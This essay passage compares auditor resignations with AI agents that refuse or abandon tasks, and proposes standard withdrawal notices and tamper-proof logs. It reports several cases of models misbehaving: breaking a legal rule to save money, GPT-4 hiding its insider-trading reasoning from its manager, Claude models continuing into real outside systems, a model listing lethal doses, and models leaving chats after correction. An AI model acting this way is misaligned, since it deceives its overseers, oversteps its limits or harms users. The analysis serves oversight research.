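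SpiceJet stressed that the auditor had issued a disclaimer, not an adverse opinion. That is correct, but not very reassuring, because a disclaimer means the auditor does not know whether the accounts are fair. After press reports that the auditor could not verify transactions worth more than 40 billion rupees, the airline denied withholding anything important from investors. It attributed the movement in its shares to market conditions and investor sentiment, according to Free Press Journal's *SpiceJet Denies Withholding Info From Stock Exchanges Amid ₹4,000 Crore Audit Concerns* (2026).

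The shares fell 4.96% on Monday, December 7, from 8.46 rupees to 8.04, but this is weak evidence of how investors reacted to the resignation. By mid-morning the shares had reached the stock exchange's 5% daily limit, which stopped the price from falling further that day. At that point, IANS's *SpiceJet hits lower circuit after FY26 loss, auditor flags survival concerns* (2026) attributed the fall to the airline's huge loss and the auditor's doubts about its survival, and did not mention the resignation. On Tuesday morning the shares were down about another 5%, according to IANS's *SpiceJet blames financial constraints for operational issues; shares slip 5 pc* (2026).

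### The three sets of rules compared

| | United States | United Kingdom | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must anyone give a reason? | No | Yes, for listed companies, banks and insurers | Yes |
| Who speaks? | The company, then the auditor in a letter | The auditor | The auditor, on a set form, then the audit committee |
| To whom? | The SEC and the public | The company, which must tell shareholders if the auditor reports something they should know | The company, which must publish the reasons, and the Registrar |
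| How soon? | Four business days for the company, up to ten more for the letter | With the notice of resignation | 24 hours after the company receives the reasons, 30 days for the Registrar |
| May the auditor leave before finishing its report? | Yes, as EY did | Yes, as Crowe did | No, though it may give a disclaimer |

India's written rules are the most demanding, but their effect depends on companies following them promptly. SpiceJet's board had its auditor's resignation letter by Saturday, and the airline told the stock exchanges on Monday, which seems to have missed SEBI's 24-hour deadline. SpiceJet says it met its disclosure duties.

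India's rule against auditors leaving early helps investors who need figures, but it can delay the news that the auditor wants to go. Under the US and UK rules, investors get the news sooner but may wait longer for the figures. Super Micro's investors, for example, learned of EY's distrust within days of its resignation, then waited almost four months for audited accounts.

### Are reasons more informative when the law requires them?

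Two older British studies, one by Dunn and Stewart and one by Dunn and colleagues, found that auditors' resignation letters seldom mentioned a problem. But those auditors worked under an earlier law that required them to disclose only what they thought shareholders or creditors should know, and they could decide that there was nothing to disclose.

In its letter, MHA said there was nothing that shareholders needed to know, but it also described a dispute with management over the audit. Under the old law, it could have left out the dispute. Some of the empty letters from the 1990s may therefore have come from auditors who had similar disputes. The newer duty to state reasons seems to produce more information, at least in this case.

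American investors seem to pay attention to specific explanations, since Whisenant and colleagues found that share prices reacted more to some kinds of warning than to others. But this does not show that legally requiring auditors to explain their departures would produce specific explanations. US auditors sometimes volunteer them. In 2024, for example, Barton CPA left BorrowMoney.com, a small Florida company, over concerns about management's integrity linked to an SEC investigation, according to Intelligize.

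A good test would compare British resignation statements from before and after the law changed, and check whether the stated reasons predict restatements or failures. Burks and Stevens did something similar for American dismissals and found that the disclosures did not help predict restatements. Until someone runs the British test, the case for requiring auditors to give reasons rests largely on individual examples. Those that reach the news are probably more dramatic than usual, and most departing auditors may still give routine reasons, such as a disagreement over fees.

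### The costs and benefits of explaining

A stated reason helps the people who have to act on a resignation. Super Micro's special committee had specific accusations to examine, and Crowe's successor and regulator could weigh its reasons before the new firm took over. Stating a reason can also protect a company. MHA's explanation made it clear that the film rights were not the disaster shareholders might otherwise have imagined.

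But if the stated reason is wrong or exaggerated, the company may suffer serious harm before anyone can check whether the reason is accurate. Super Micro's shares lost a third of their value in a day, and the special committee took more than a month to report. A company can deny the accusation at once, but investors have little reason to believe the denial, since a guilty company would do the same.

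A duty to explain may also discourage auditors from resigning. In the version of the earlier illustration with a possible loss of $40 million, an auditor earning $1 million from a client would resign if it put the chance of false accounts above 2.5%. If explaining its resignation added $1 million in expected legal costs, it would resign only above 5%. Auditors would then leave 20 of the 1,000 imaginary clients instead of 100, and the average chance of false accounts after a resignation would rise from 7.2% to 20%. Each resignation would be a stronger warning, but investors in the 80 companies whose auditors no longer resigned would get no warning.

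Legal protection for honest statements would reduce this cost. Section 10A already protects American auditors when they report illegal acts to the SEC, but not when they write a public letter. Broader protection would also make it easier for an auditor to blame its own failings on a client, so the protection would probably have to exclude statements the auditor knew were false.

Even a full explanation usually comes late. EY first raised its concerns about Super Micro three months before investors read them, and 68 days passed between Kalyaniwalla & Mistry's letter to SpiceJet and the announcement of the firm's resignation. Private warnings give a company a chance to fix the problem, and many companies probably do. But investors who buy shares in the meantime don't know the auditor has raised concerns.

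## What can others learn today when an AI agent declines or abandons a task?

Outsiders can often see that an AI agent has stopped, but they seldom learn why. Developers have created codes for some refusals, and one agent can tell another that it has rejected a task, but it has no standard way to add that it found, say, forged invoices. The codes work best for automatic safety filters and worst when the agent itself judges that something is wrong, which is the case most like an auditor's resignation.

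### What the deployer's software receives

Suppose an agent that prepares a supplier's invoices for payment runs on Claude, Anthropic's language model. Each reply Claude returns to the deployer's software includes a short code for why the reply ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven of these codes. Most are routine, such as those for a finished reply or a reply that reached its length limit, but one is "refusal".

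That code comes from safety classifiers, programs that screen for prohibited content. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the software usually also receives a category and a short explanation, though sometimes both are empty. The five categories are cyberattacks, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and a general category for other harms. A refusal over forged invoices would presumably fall into the general category, and the deployer would learn very little from it.

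Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger most refusal categories. If a classifier refuses a request before Claude has written anything, Anthropic charges for it only in the categories for biological harm, competing models and private reasoning, because it measures few false alarms there. A deployer therefore has more reason to trust a refusal in one of these three categories than one about cyberattacks.

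If Claude itself declines, perhaps because the invoices look forged, the software receives ordinary text, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains. A person reading the reply would see the refusal, but a program that checked only the code would probably treat the reply as finished work.

| What happened | What the deployer's software receives | Does it get a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| A safety classifier blocked the request | The code "refusal" | Usually a broad category |
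| Claude itself declined | Ordinary text, normally with the code for a finished reply | Only if Claude gives one in the text |
| The reply reached its length limit | A code for the limit | Yes |
| Claude treated its turn as over | Occasionally an empty reply, with the code for a finished one | No |
| The server was overloaded | An error | Yes |

Deployers can easily miss even refusals that carry a code. Anthropic's system delivers them as successful responses, so a deployer that monitors only errors will not notice them. In a batch of requests, a refused request is marked "succeeded". In Anthropic's service for running agents, the session goes idle after a refusal, sometimes with the code for a finished turn.

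A deployer can also arrange for another Claude model to take over automatically when a classifier refuses a request. The response then includes the name of the model that answered and a marker where it took over. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation can go straight to the second model. Those replies don't include the marker, but the deployer can still find the change in the usage records.

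For the supplier, this is a little like a company changing auditors without filing a Form 8-K, because the work continues and only the deployer knows that the first model stopped. The comparison is an inference, and it is partly unfair to deployers. Many refused requests are harmless, and a less capable model may be able to answer safely because Anthropic matches each model's safeguards to its abilities.

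### What another agent sees

Now suppose the supplier has its own agent, which asks the deployer's agent to process the invoices. The two might communicate through Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google released in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support it. Under this protocol, the supplier's agent can see a task number and the states that the task passes through, but not the other agent's model, tools, memory or plans.

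A task can end in four states: completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a technical reference for the protocol, "failed" means that the task finished with an error, and "rejected" means that the agent decided not to perform it, either at the start or later on. An agent that withdraws halfway can therefore report "rejected". The difference between "rejected" and "cancelled" is roughly the one Item 304 draws between an auditor's resignation and dismissal.

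But an agent can reject a task because it "can't or won't proceed", so one that cannot read the invoices' file format might report the same state as one that thinks the invoices are forged. A status consists of the state, an optional message and a time, with no field for a coded reason. The agent could give its reason in the message or in a free-form field for extra data, but the protocol sets no format for reasons, so the supplier's software would have nothing standard to check for.

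The agent's developers also influence which state it reports. In the sample code that Ghumare reproduces, the developer's program sends the status updates. A deployer that wanted to hide a dispute could have its software report every withdrawal as a technical failure. This is an inference from how the protocol works, and perhaps no deployer does it. It would resemble a company dismissing its auditor to avoid reporting a resignation, except that the agent could not correct the record, as an auditor can in an Exhibit 16 letter.

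Sometimes the supplier's agent receives no task state. The protocol lets an agent answer a simple request with a message and never create a task, so a refusal could be plain text. An agent could also go quiet while the task is still marked as "working", and the supplier could not tell whether the agent was slow, had crashed or had stopped on purpose.

### What developers ask of their models

A refusal is more useful to outsiders if they can count on models to refuse openly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model, and Anthropic also uses it in training. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi quotes its main passage on open refusal. If Claude helps with a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is holding back. It should not sandbag, which means deliberately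 doing worse work while implying that it is doing its best. thezvi considers this a good rule for people too.

According to the same passage, Claude should act as a "transparent conscientious objector". It should be open about not helping, but it may keep its reasons to itself if that seems prudent. US companies have much the same freedom to withhold the reasons when an auditor leaves.

The passage also concerns openness "within the conversation", so the deployer's staff should learn that Claude has declined, but the supplier may not be part of it.

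The constitution is much more restrictive about telling outsiders. For now, Askell and colleagues want Claude to essentially rule out reporting wrongdoing to third parties without authorisation, because they do not think its judgement is good enough yet and a false accusation could do serious harm. An agent that found forged invoices could refuse to process them and tell its deployer, but it should not contact the police on its own initiative. An auditor in a similar position might have a legal duty under Section 10A to report to the SEC.

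OpenAI's Model Spec, discussed in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), sets out how the company's models should behave. The 2025 version forbids models to take illegal actions and tells them not to act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. The two companies therefore take similar positions. A model may refuse to take part in wrongdoing, but it should let people decide whether to alert outsiders.

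That cautious policy is reasonable while models still raise false alarms. But when the deployer is the wrongdoer, the agent can tell the deployer, who already knows, and the supplier or the bank may never find out.

### Why models leave conversations

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two Claude models a tool for ending some conversations in its chat product, mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare that matters. The tool was not meant to warn outsiders, but experiments with such tools show what makes a model leave when it has the choice.

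In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) took real conversations between people and OpenAI's older chatbots and had three other models, all publicly downloadable, continue them. The models could leave a conversation by using a tool, writing a set phrase, or answering a direct question about whether they wanted to go.

Models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. The higher figures are probably exaggerated, because the direct question produced some false exits and models left up to four times as often when another model had written the earlier replies. After correcting for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimated real rates of 0.06% to 7%. The highest rate is more than a hundred times the lowest, so an exit is hard to interpret without knowing how often that model leaves by that method.

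The researchers also examined 8,319 cases in which one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, left the conversation, and the reasons it gave. Many involved harmful requests or abusive users. The model also left when a user corrected its mistakes, when a conversation became disgusting, or when a user pretended to be the assistant. In some cases, the stated reason was a loss of confidence in its ability to give accurate information.

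Auditors also leave for innocent reasons, such as a shortage of staff, but an investor can at least guess at those. Few suppliers would guess that an agent had abandoned their invoices because someone had corrected its arithmetic. The model's own explanation may not reveal the reason either, since Ensign and colleagues caution that such self-reports can be unreliable.

In up to 13% of the real conversations, a model chose to leave although it would probably not have refused the request. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, generally made models refuse less often but leave more often. An overseer who counted only refusals would therefore miss some exits, perhaps including cases where a user was manipulating the model.

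These were fairly small models, and they were chatting, not carrying out tasks for a deployer. Mehta (2026), in *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse*, tested a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 208 conversations. In 112 of them, the comparison group, the model had no way to leave. In the other 96 it had an exit tool, and Mehta told it to leave only as a last resort or if the user asked it to, and never if the user might be in danger. In each conversation, a scripted user sent five to eight messages and did not back down.

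| What the user did | Conversations with the exit tool | Times the model left |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to end the chat | 12 | 12 |
| Kept making harmful requests | 16 | 8 |
| Sent the same pointless message again and again | 8 | 2 |
| Was rude but focused on a task | 12 | 2 |
| Hurled insults | 16 | 0 |
| Claimed authority over the model, or begged it to stay | 24 | 0 |
| Was in serious distress | 8 | 0 |

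The model mostly followed its instructions, and it was much more selective about when to leave than the models in the earlier study. It even stayed when users insulted it, although Mehta's instructions allowed it to leave over persistent abuse. But it also left two users who were merely rude.

Those two exits matter because ordinary frustration is probably much more common than persistent harmful requests. Suppose that out of 100 conversations, 10 involve persistent harmful requests and 90 involve rude users. At the rates Mehta found, the model would leave five of the harmful conversations and 15 of the rude ones. An exit would raise the chance that the user had made harmful requests from 10% to 25%. If the model stayed, the chance would fall only to about 6%.

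These estimates come from only 28 conversations, so the true figures could be very different. But they resemble the earlier illustration for auditors, in which a resignation was a reason to worry more but not to assume the worst.

The model gave a reason and a type of trigger every time it used the exit tool, so recording a stated reason is technically easy. Without that record, an outsider would have struggled to spot trouble from the model's tone, because having the exit tool made its replies more conciliatory when users were abusive or kept making harmful requests. Those replies scored just under half a point higher on a five-point scale than they did without the tool.

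### Should agents refuse illegal tasks?

Mehta's model left partly because Mehta had told it when to leave. In *Law-Following AI*, O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue for a firmer basis for refusal, in which developers design AI agents to refuse illegal acts even when the person they work for tells them to break the law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for whoever they serve.

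Their argument draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A human agent does not have to obey unlawful instructions and is still liable for following them. Fear of punishment therefore gives people a reason to refuse. An AI agent has no such fear, so this check disappears unless its designers build in some other restraint.

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who punishes a prisoner by having his medicine withheld, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but he might have nobody to sue if an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing. They also point out that a would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. The public would lose that protection if AI henchmen staffed the government.

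*Law-Following AI* argues that the law can impose duties on an AI agent without giving it any rights, which answers a possible objection that only a person can have legal duties. It compares the agent to a knife that could sense it was about to be used in a murder and retract its own blade, as we would reasonably require such a knife to do.

The proposal is narrower than its title suggests, since O'Keefe and colleagues would not require agents to obey every minor law or to stop whenever there is any legal risk. They think the case is strongest for government work, where they would require agents to pass tests before deployment, and they are unsure how far to go with private companies. They expect some customers to prefer henchmen, since every legal restriction makes an agent less useful to someone who wants to break the law, so they would not leave the matter to the market.

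Deciding what is illegal is a harder problem for the agent. It could try to predict how a court would rule, but some questions never reach a court. An agent's refusal would therefore show only that the agent thought an act was probably illegal.

*Law-Following AI* does not propose that agents report crimes to outsiders. Its closest suggestions would give people information about an agent before they deal with it. Developers might have to disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably. Government agents might refuse to do business with any agent that lacked an ID showing it had passed a test of lawfulness. This information could help a supplier choose whom to trust, but it would not explain why an agent had stopped work on the supplier's invoices.

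O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that in an autocracy, agents that strictly followed the law could be used to watch and report dissidents. This is a good reason to be wary of a general duty to report, but a weaker objection to a narrow duty like the one in Section 10A, which covers one kind of professional and one regulator.

If an agent refuses to pay a forged invoice and reports it to no one, the deployer could still give the job to a less scrupulous agent or to an employee. Unless someone else told the supplier or the bank, the refusal would protect only the agent's developer.

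### When an agent carries on

Today, a finished task is weak evidence that the agent noticed nothing illegal. It would be good evidence if agents reliably refused illegal work, but in Mehta's experiment, the model stayed in eight of the conversations with persistent harmful requests and gave the user dangerous information in two of those eight. In one, a user who claimed to be a medical student asked for the lethal doses of common painkillers, and the model listed them in a table.

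Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested a case closer to the invoice example. They asked twelve models, each acting as a purchasing assistant at an imaginary company, to choose one of five suppliers of printer toner. The models' instructions included a state rule requiring a supplier with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

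When the instructions stated the rule only as a command, ten of the twelve models always obeyed it. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, exactly what the company would save by breaking the rule. Five models still always obeyed, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash went from always obeying to obeying 34% of the time. Mentioning the fine seems to have turned a legal duty into a financial risk worth taking. Requests from managers to save money also led to many violations.

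The models had to choose a supplier, so the experiment does not show how often they would have withdrawn if given the option. It does show that a model can know about a legal rule, break it and complete the task without any outward sign of trouble, since a supplier would have seen only a normal order.

An overseer who could read the model's stated reasoning would have learned much more. In 94% of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the rule it was about to break. The other 6% came mainly from a few models. But stated reasoning is not always so revealing. Okamoto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, made an illegal insider trade under pressure and then hid its reasoning from its manager.

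More capable models can also keep going when they should stop. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described Claude models that had continued into real outside systems during tests.

An auditor that stays with a client eventually signs an opinion and can be sued for carelessness, but an agent that finishes processing a batch of invoices normally makes no statement about whether they were genuine. It may have checked them and found nothing wrong, never looked, or noticed a forgery and paid it anyway. The supplier and the bank would see the same completed task in each case.

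## What would make an AI agent's withdrawal legible and credible?

A withdrawal is legible if outsiders can recognise it and tell why it happened, and credible if it gives them good reason to think something is wrong. A short standard notice, modelled on the filings that follow an auditor's departure, could make withdrawals legible with little new technology. Making them credible is harder because an agent, unlike an auditor, gives up no fee when it stops. Outsiders would have to rely on how often the agent has been right before, on records the deployer cannot rewrite, and on some company losing money when the agent is wrong.

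None of the rules and protocols described so far requires such a notice. Researchers have proposed several of its parts, such as identifiers for agents, protected records and channels for reporting incidents. Combining them, and taking the notice's fields from audit rules, is an inference.

### A sample notice

Suppose a wholesaler's agent is processing 240 invoices from a haulage firm and comes to believe that eleven of them are false. It asks for the delivery notes, receives none and stops. It could then file this notice:

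| Field | Sample entry | Audit rule it copies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Invoice agent 41, with its model, version and deployer | The company names its auditor |
| Who ended the task, and when | The agent withdrew on November 10, 2026, at 10:47 | "Resigned", "declined to stand for re-election" or "was dismissed", with the date |
| Ground, from a fixed list | Suspected false documents | Item 304's list of reportable events |
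| Work done and undone | 152 invoices paid, 77 not yet checked, 11 disputed and unpaid | Loosely, India's rule that an auditor must finish certain reports before it leaves |
| Warning to the deployer | The agent asked for delivery notes at 10:05 and had no reply by 10:45 | Section 10A, under which the auditor first tells management and the audit committee |
| Deployer's account | "The warehouse log was down that week. The deliveries took place." | The company's own disclosure under Item 304 |
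| Agent's statement, which the deployer cannot edit | "Eleven invoices charge for deliveries that are missing from the warehouse log." | The Exhibit 16 letter |
| Access for the next agent | It may read the whole file | Whether the former auditor may answer its successor's questions fully |

The field for who ended the task would offer three choices: the agent, the deployer, or a technical failure. A deployer might try to avoid an awkward notice by stopping the agent as soon as it complained, much as a company can dismiss an auditor that is about to resign. The notice should therefore be required whenever a task ends after an unanswered warning, whoever ended it. The recorded times would help readers spot such preemptive stops, just as the date of an auditor's dismissal can reveal more than the stated reason.

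The list of grounds should be short enough for software to act on. It might contain suspected illegality, suspected false documents, missing permission, suspected tampering with the agent's instructions, a conflict with the developer's rules, and doubt about the agent's own ability. The last ground would separate some harmless exits from worrying ones, since models sometimes leave conversations after a user corrects them. The notice should also distinguish suspicions from conclusions, as Item 304 does.

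An agent's stated ground for withdrawing is useful only if someone can check it. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a claim about an agent must name the policy, actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" fails this test, and so would a withdrawal notice that merely called the invoices suspicious.

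The agent's statement in the sample is easier to check, because it cites eleven invoices and one log. The agent was wrong if the log shows the deliveries. But if the log was down, as the deployer says, the missing entries don't show whether the deliveries were made. Zhao would call that case undecidable and treat the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

Unlike an auditor writing an Exhibit 16 letter, the agent should have to state its own ground whatever the deployer writes.

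*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a common format for records of what agents do. It lists refusals among the events to record and terminations among the signals an agent should emit, but its sample records have no field for why an agent stopped. The document is a proposal to the IETF, an internet standards body, and is not yet a standard.

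### Who should receive the notice?

The deployer's compliance staff should get the whole notice at once, because they can look for the delivery notes. These staff should not be the people who set the task, since an employee who had slipped in the false invoices would have every reason to suppress the notice. The next agent, or the person who takes over, should read all of it before starting, for the same reason that a new auditor has to question the old one.

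The developer needs to know the agent's reason for withdrawing, the model's version and the eventual outcome, but it doesn't need the invoices. It could then count how often its agents withdraw wrongly. The haulage firm needs to know that the agent has stopped and which invoices remain unpaid. Telling the firm the reason would alert a forger or insult an honest supplier.

A regulator should probably hear only about cases the deployer fails to settle. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) outlines a process for machines that report wrongdoing by the company that makes or runs them. The machine reports first to internal compliance, then to an independent auditor, then to a regulator, an order that resembles the one in Section 10A. It may skip internal compliance in an urgent case. Someone must also screen each report, for example by checking that reliable evidence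 does not contradict it.

A dishonest deployer is harder to deal with. Suppose the wholesaler had invented sales invoices to borrow against, and its agent normally sent the bank a weekly list of invoices. The wholesaler would not tell the bank, its victim, why its agent had withdrawn. The bank should at least learn of the withdrawal, so that it could ask the reason. A refusal to answer would be informative, as it is when a company stops its former auditor from talking to the next one.

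Such a notice does not have to break the developers' current rules. Anthropic wants Claude to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, but a deployer could authorise the notice when it installs the agent. Slavkovik and colleagues quote a definition of machine whistleblowing that covers only disclosures made without the user's explicit instruction or confirmation, so an agreed notice would arguably not count as whistleblowing under that definition. A dishonest deployer would have little reason to agree unless the law or its bank required it.

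### How often would the agent be right?

The fee an auditor gives up by resigning offers investors a rough idea of how strong its suspicion must have been. For an agent, a measured error rate could provide this information directly. Suppose 500 of 100,000 tasks are unlawful, and an agent withdraws from 90% of those and, by mistake, from 1% of the rest.

| | Unlawful tasks | Lawful tasks | Share unlawful |
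|---|---|---|---|
| Agent withdraws (1% false withdrawals) | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| Agent finishes | 50 | 98,505 | 0.05% |
| Agent withdraws (0.1% false withdrawals) | 450 | About 100 | 82% |
| Agent finishes | 50 | About 99,400 | 0.05% |

An agent that wrongly withdraws from 1% of lawful tasks is still wrong in more than two-thirds of its withdrawals, because lawful tasks are so much more common than unlawful ones. Cutting that 1% to 0.1% raises the share of withdrawals that are right to 82%. Catching every unlawful task while leaving the rate at 1% would raise the share only to 33%. A developer that wants people to believe its agents when they withdraw should therefore work mainly on reducing wrongful withdrawals.

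The figures also depend on how many of the deployer's tasks are unlawful. If only 50 of an honest firm's 100,000 tasks were unlawful, the first agent would be right in 4% of its withdrawals and the more accurate one in 31%. The same notice is therefore weaker evidence against a firm with a good record.

The deployer's reply can make the remaining notices more reliable. Of the 1,445 withdrawals at the 1% rate, 995 are false and 450 involve an unlawful task. If the deployer clears up 950 of the false ones by producing a document and abandons 300 of the unlawful tasks, 195 cases remain unsettled, and 150 of them (77%) involve an unlawful task. These numbers are invented, but they show why a regulator might do better to wait for the unsettled cases than to read every notice.

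Measuring such rates takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that an agent wrongly withdraws from fewer than one in 1,000 lawful tasks, a tester would need about 3,000 lawful tasks with no false withdrawals. Missed cases are even harder to find in real work. In the example, only about one finished task in 2,000 is unlawful, so an inspector could check 1,000 and easily find none. Testers could instead plant tasks they know to be unlawful, much as Zhao suggests testing audit methods by seeding known violations.

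An error rate also applies only to the setup in which it was measured. In the exit experiments by Ensign and colleagues, the rates changed even with the wording of the question and the order in which it mentioned leaving and staying. A developer that changed the model, the exit tool or the instructions would have to measure the error rate again.

An independent tester should do the measuring, and outsiders need a reason to trust that tester too. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a survey of shared systems that agents might need, describes the case of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies. TRUSTe often did not do the checks it claimed to do, and one study found that the websites it certified were less trustworthy than others. Websites with something to hide had the most to gain from an easily obtained seal, and developers of unreliable agents could be drawn to a lax tester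 for the same reason.

### Records the deployer cannot rewrite

A low error rate is of little use if the deployer can delete the agent's withdrawal notice. The software that runs an agent, called a harness, passes the model's requests to other programs and usually keeps the only log of what happened. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen harnesses and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

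A common remedy is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that a later change to any entry breaks the chain. However, this does not ensure that the record was true when it was written. Dai and colleagues made one harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14, and the chain passed its own check in all 28.

A withdrawal can also go unrecorded by accident. SWE-agent, a popular harness, accepts only one request per turn. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the whole reply, prompted the model for a single request, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. These or similar gaps appeared in 19 of 28 runs with one of the models. If a rejected reply had included the model's reason for stopping, the log would not have shown it.

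Comparing the log with a second record kept outside the harness catches alterations much better than careful reading does. Among the AI readers that Dai and colleagues tested, the one that least often flagged clean records caught only about half of the altered ones, and a panel of people caught 37%. In a test whose rules the researchers fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

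The company that hosts the model may already have such a second record. In the same test, the model provider's stored copy of every exchange matched the outside record exactly. A developer that hosts its own model could therefore keep the agent's statement where the deployer cannot alter or delete it. This would not work for a model that the deployer runs on its own computers.

Zhao explains why a signed log alone can never prove that nothing is missing. If an agent withdraws from a task and the deployer leaves that notice out before signing the log, the result is the same log the deployer would have signed after an otherwise identical week with no withdrawal. A reader can tell the two weeks apart only with a record from someone else.

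That record could simply be a count. If the provider's records show 1,000 tasks starting in a week and the deployer can produce 998 results and one withdrawal notice, one task is unaccounted for. An overseer would not know how that task ended but would have reason to ask about it.

Another option is to register each notice in a public log that only accepts additions. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest registering only a fingerprint of a record, so the content stays private but nobody can later deny that it existed. They concede that their design fails if everyone who keeps a record colludes. The design also cannot ensure that the model behind the agent behaves well, and an agent given false information can sincerely write a false statement.

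Rules on record-keeping are coming, though none is aimed at withdrawals. From December 2, 2027, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require AI systems in certain high-risk uses to be able to log events automatically. Zhao points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

### Knowing which agent withdrew

Outsiders also need to know that the notice came from the agent that did the work, since a rival of the haulage firm could send a fake one. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) warns that a system's name in a message proves nothing, because any attacker can copy it. It also argues for identifying each running copy of a system separately. If someone had hijacked invoice agent 41, investigators would need to distinguish it from every other agent that used the same model.

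*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) proposes a technical answer, which is to give each agent exactly one identifier and a short-lived digital credential to prove that the identifier is its own. An IETF working group has since adopted a later version by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026). In the US, the standards institute NIST began an initiative on AI agents in February 2026 and asked for comments on a paper about agents' identity, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

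An identifier is more useful when it leads to someone who can answer for the agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that an identifier could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that their names need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold them and reveal them only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

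Identifying the agent also lets people build a track record for it. A bank that had received 40 notices from the same kind of agent and found 30 of them justified could take the next one seriously without knowing how the model works.

### Who loses something when the agent is wrong?

An agent has no fee to lose, but its developer could promise to pay the deployer, say, $500 for each false withdrawal. In the earlier example, the less accurate agent makes 995 false withdrawals in 100,000 tasks, so its developer would pay about $500,000. The more accurate agent's developer would pay about $50,000.

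A developer's promise to pay deployers for false withdrawals meets Spence's condition for a useful signal, because it is much cheaper for developers whose agents rarely withdraw falsely. This is an inference from the theory. The promise would need an independent referee, since a deployer that got paid for false withdrawals would be tempted to call every withdrawal false. The developer would also owe nothing when its agent finished an unlawful task, so it could avoid payments by building an agent that never withdrew.

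Liability could correct for that. *Law-Following AI* suggests several ways to hold people responsible for agents that break the law. A court might treat the use of such an agent as careless in itself, or award extra damages against a developer that recklessly failed to make its agent follow the law. If the agent tricked a customer into a bad contract, the customer could cancel it.

*Law-Following AI* also doubts that liability would be enough. Unlawful acts by agents may be hard to detect, the cause of the harm may be hard to prove, and a small company may be unable to pay. These doubts apply to withdrawals as well. For example, nobody will sue over the agent that paid the false invoices if the invoices are never discovered to be false.

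The deployer should have something at stake too. A deployer that replaces an objecting agent with another agent or an employee, without answering the objection, could be required to report this to its compliance staff or, in serious cases, to a regulator. This rule, modelled on Form 8-K, would let the deployer go ahead but would create a record that it knew of the objection, which could matter a good deal in court. No source on AI agents cited here proposes this duty, so the case for it rests entirely on the comparison with auditing.

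### Trying other models until one agrees

A deployer whose agent refuses a task can try another, which is opinion shopping in minutes instead of months. If each model independently refused 90% of unlawful tasks, the deployer would have a better than even chance of finding one that complied within seven attempts.

Asking a second agent is often reasonable, however, because most withdrawals in the example are mistakes. Overseers should draw different conclusions depending on which second agent the deployer chose. The table starts from the 1,445 tasks that the first agent withdrew from. Its careless agent withdraws from 10% of unlawful tasks and 0.1% of lawful ones.

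| What happens next | Unlawful tasks | Lawful tasks | Share unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally good, independent agent also withdraws | 405 | 10 | 98% |
| An equally good, independent agent finishes | 45 | 985 | 4% |
| A careless agent finishes | 405 | 994 | 29% |

If a good second agent finishes the task, the chance that the task is unlawful drops from 31% to 4%, and the deployer has a fair answer to the objection. If a careless agent finishes it, the chance barely changes. A report that an agent was replaced should therefore name the new agent.

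A deployer could still hide the trail by giving the task a new number or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that identifiers could link an agent's helpers back to the original agent, which would make splitting within one system easier to trace. But if the deployer switched to a different developer's model, neither developer would have the full record. The audit rules avoid this problem by requiring the new auditor to ask the old one. An agent could do the same only if it knew there had been an earlier agent, so a dishonest deployer running downloaded models could probably evade such a rule.

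### A thousand copies, one opinion

The 98% figure assumed that the two agents made their mistakes independently, but two copies of the same model will often make the same mistakes. If the second copy always repeated the first one's decision, both would withdraw from all 1,445 tasks, and the chance that a task was unlawful would stay at 31%, no matter how many such copies were added.

AI agents that withdraw from the same work may have judged it less independently than audit firms would. Three audit firms that turned down the same client would have reached that view with different staff and methods, whereas three agents might share a model, and agents from different developers might share training data.

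Shared errors could also appear all at once. If an update led a model to misread a tax rule, thousands of agents might withdraw from lawful tasks on the same morning, and the number of notices would make the error look like a scandal. *Law-Following AI* raises a related concern, that a single judge's unusual ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. It suggests letting a panel of randomly chosen judges settle such questions first.

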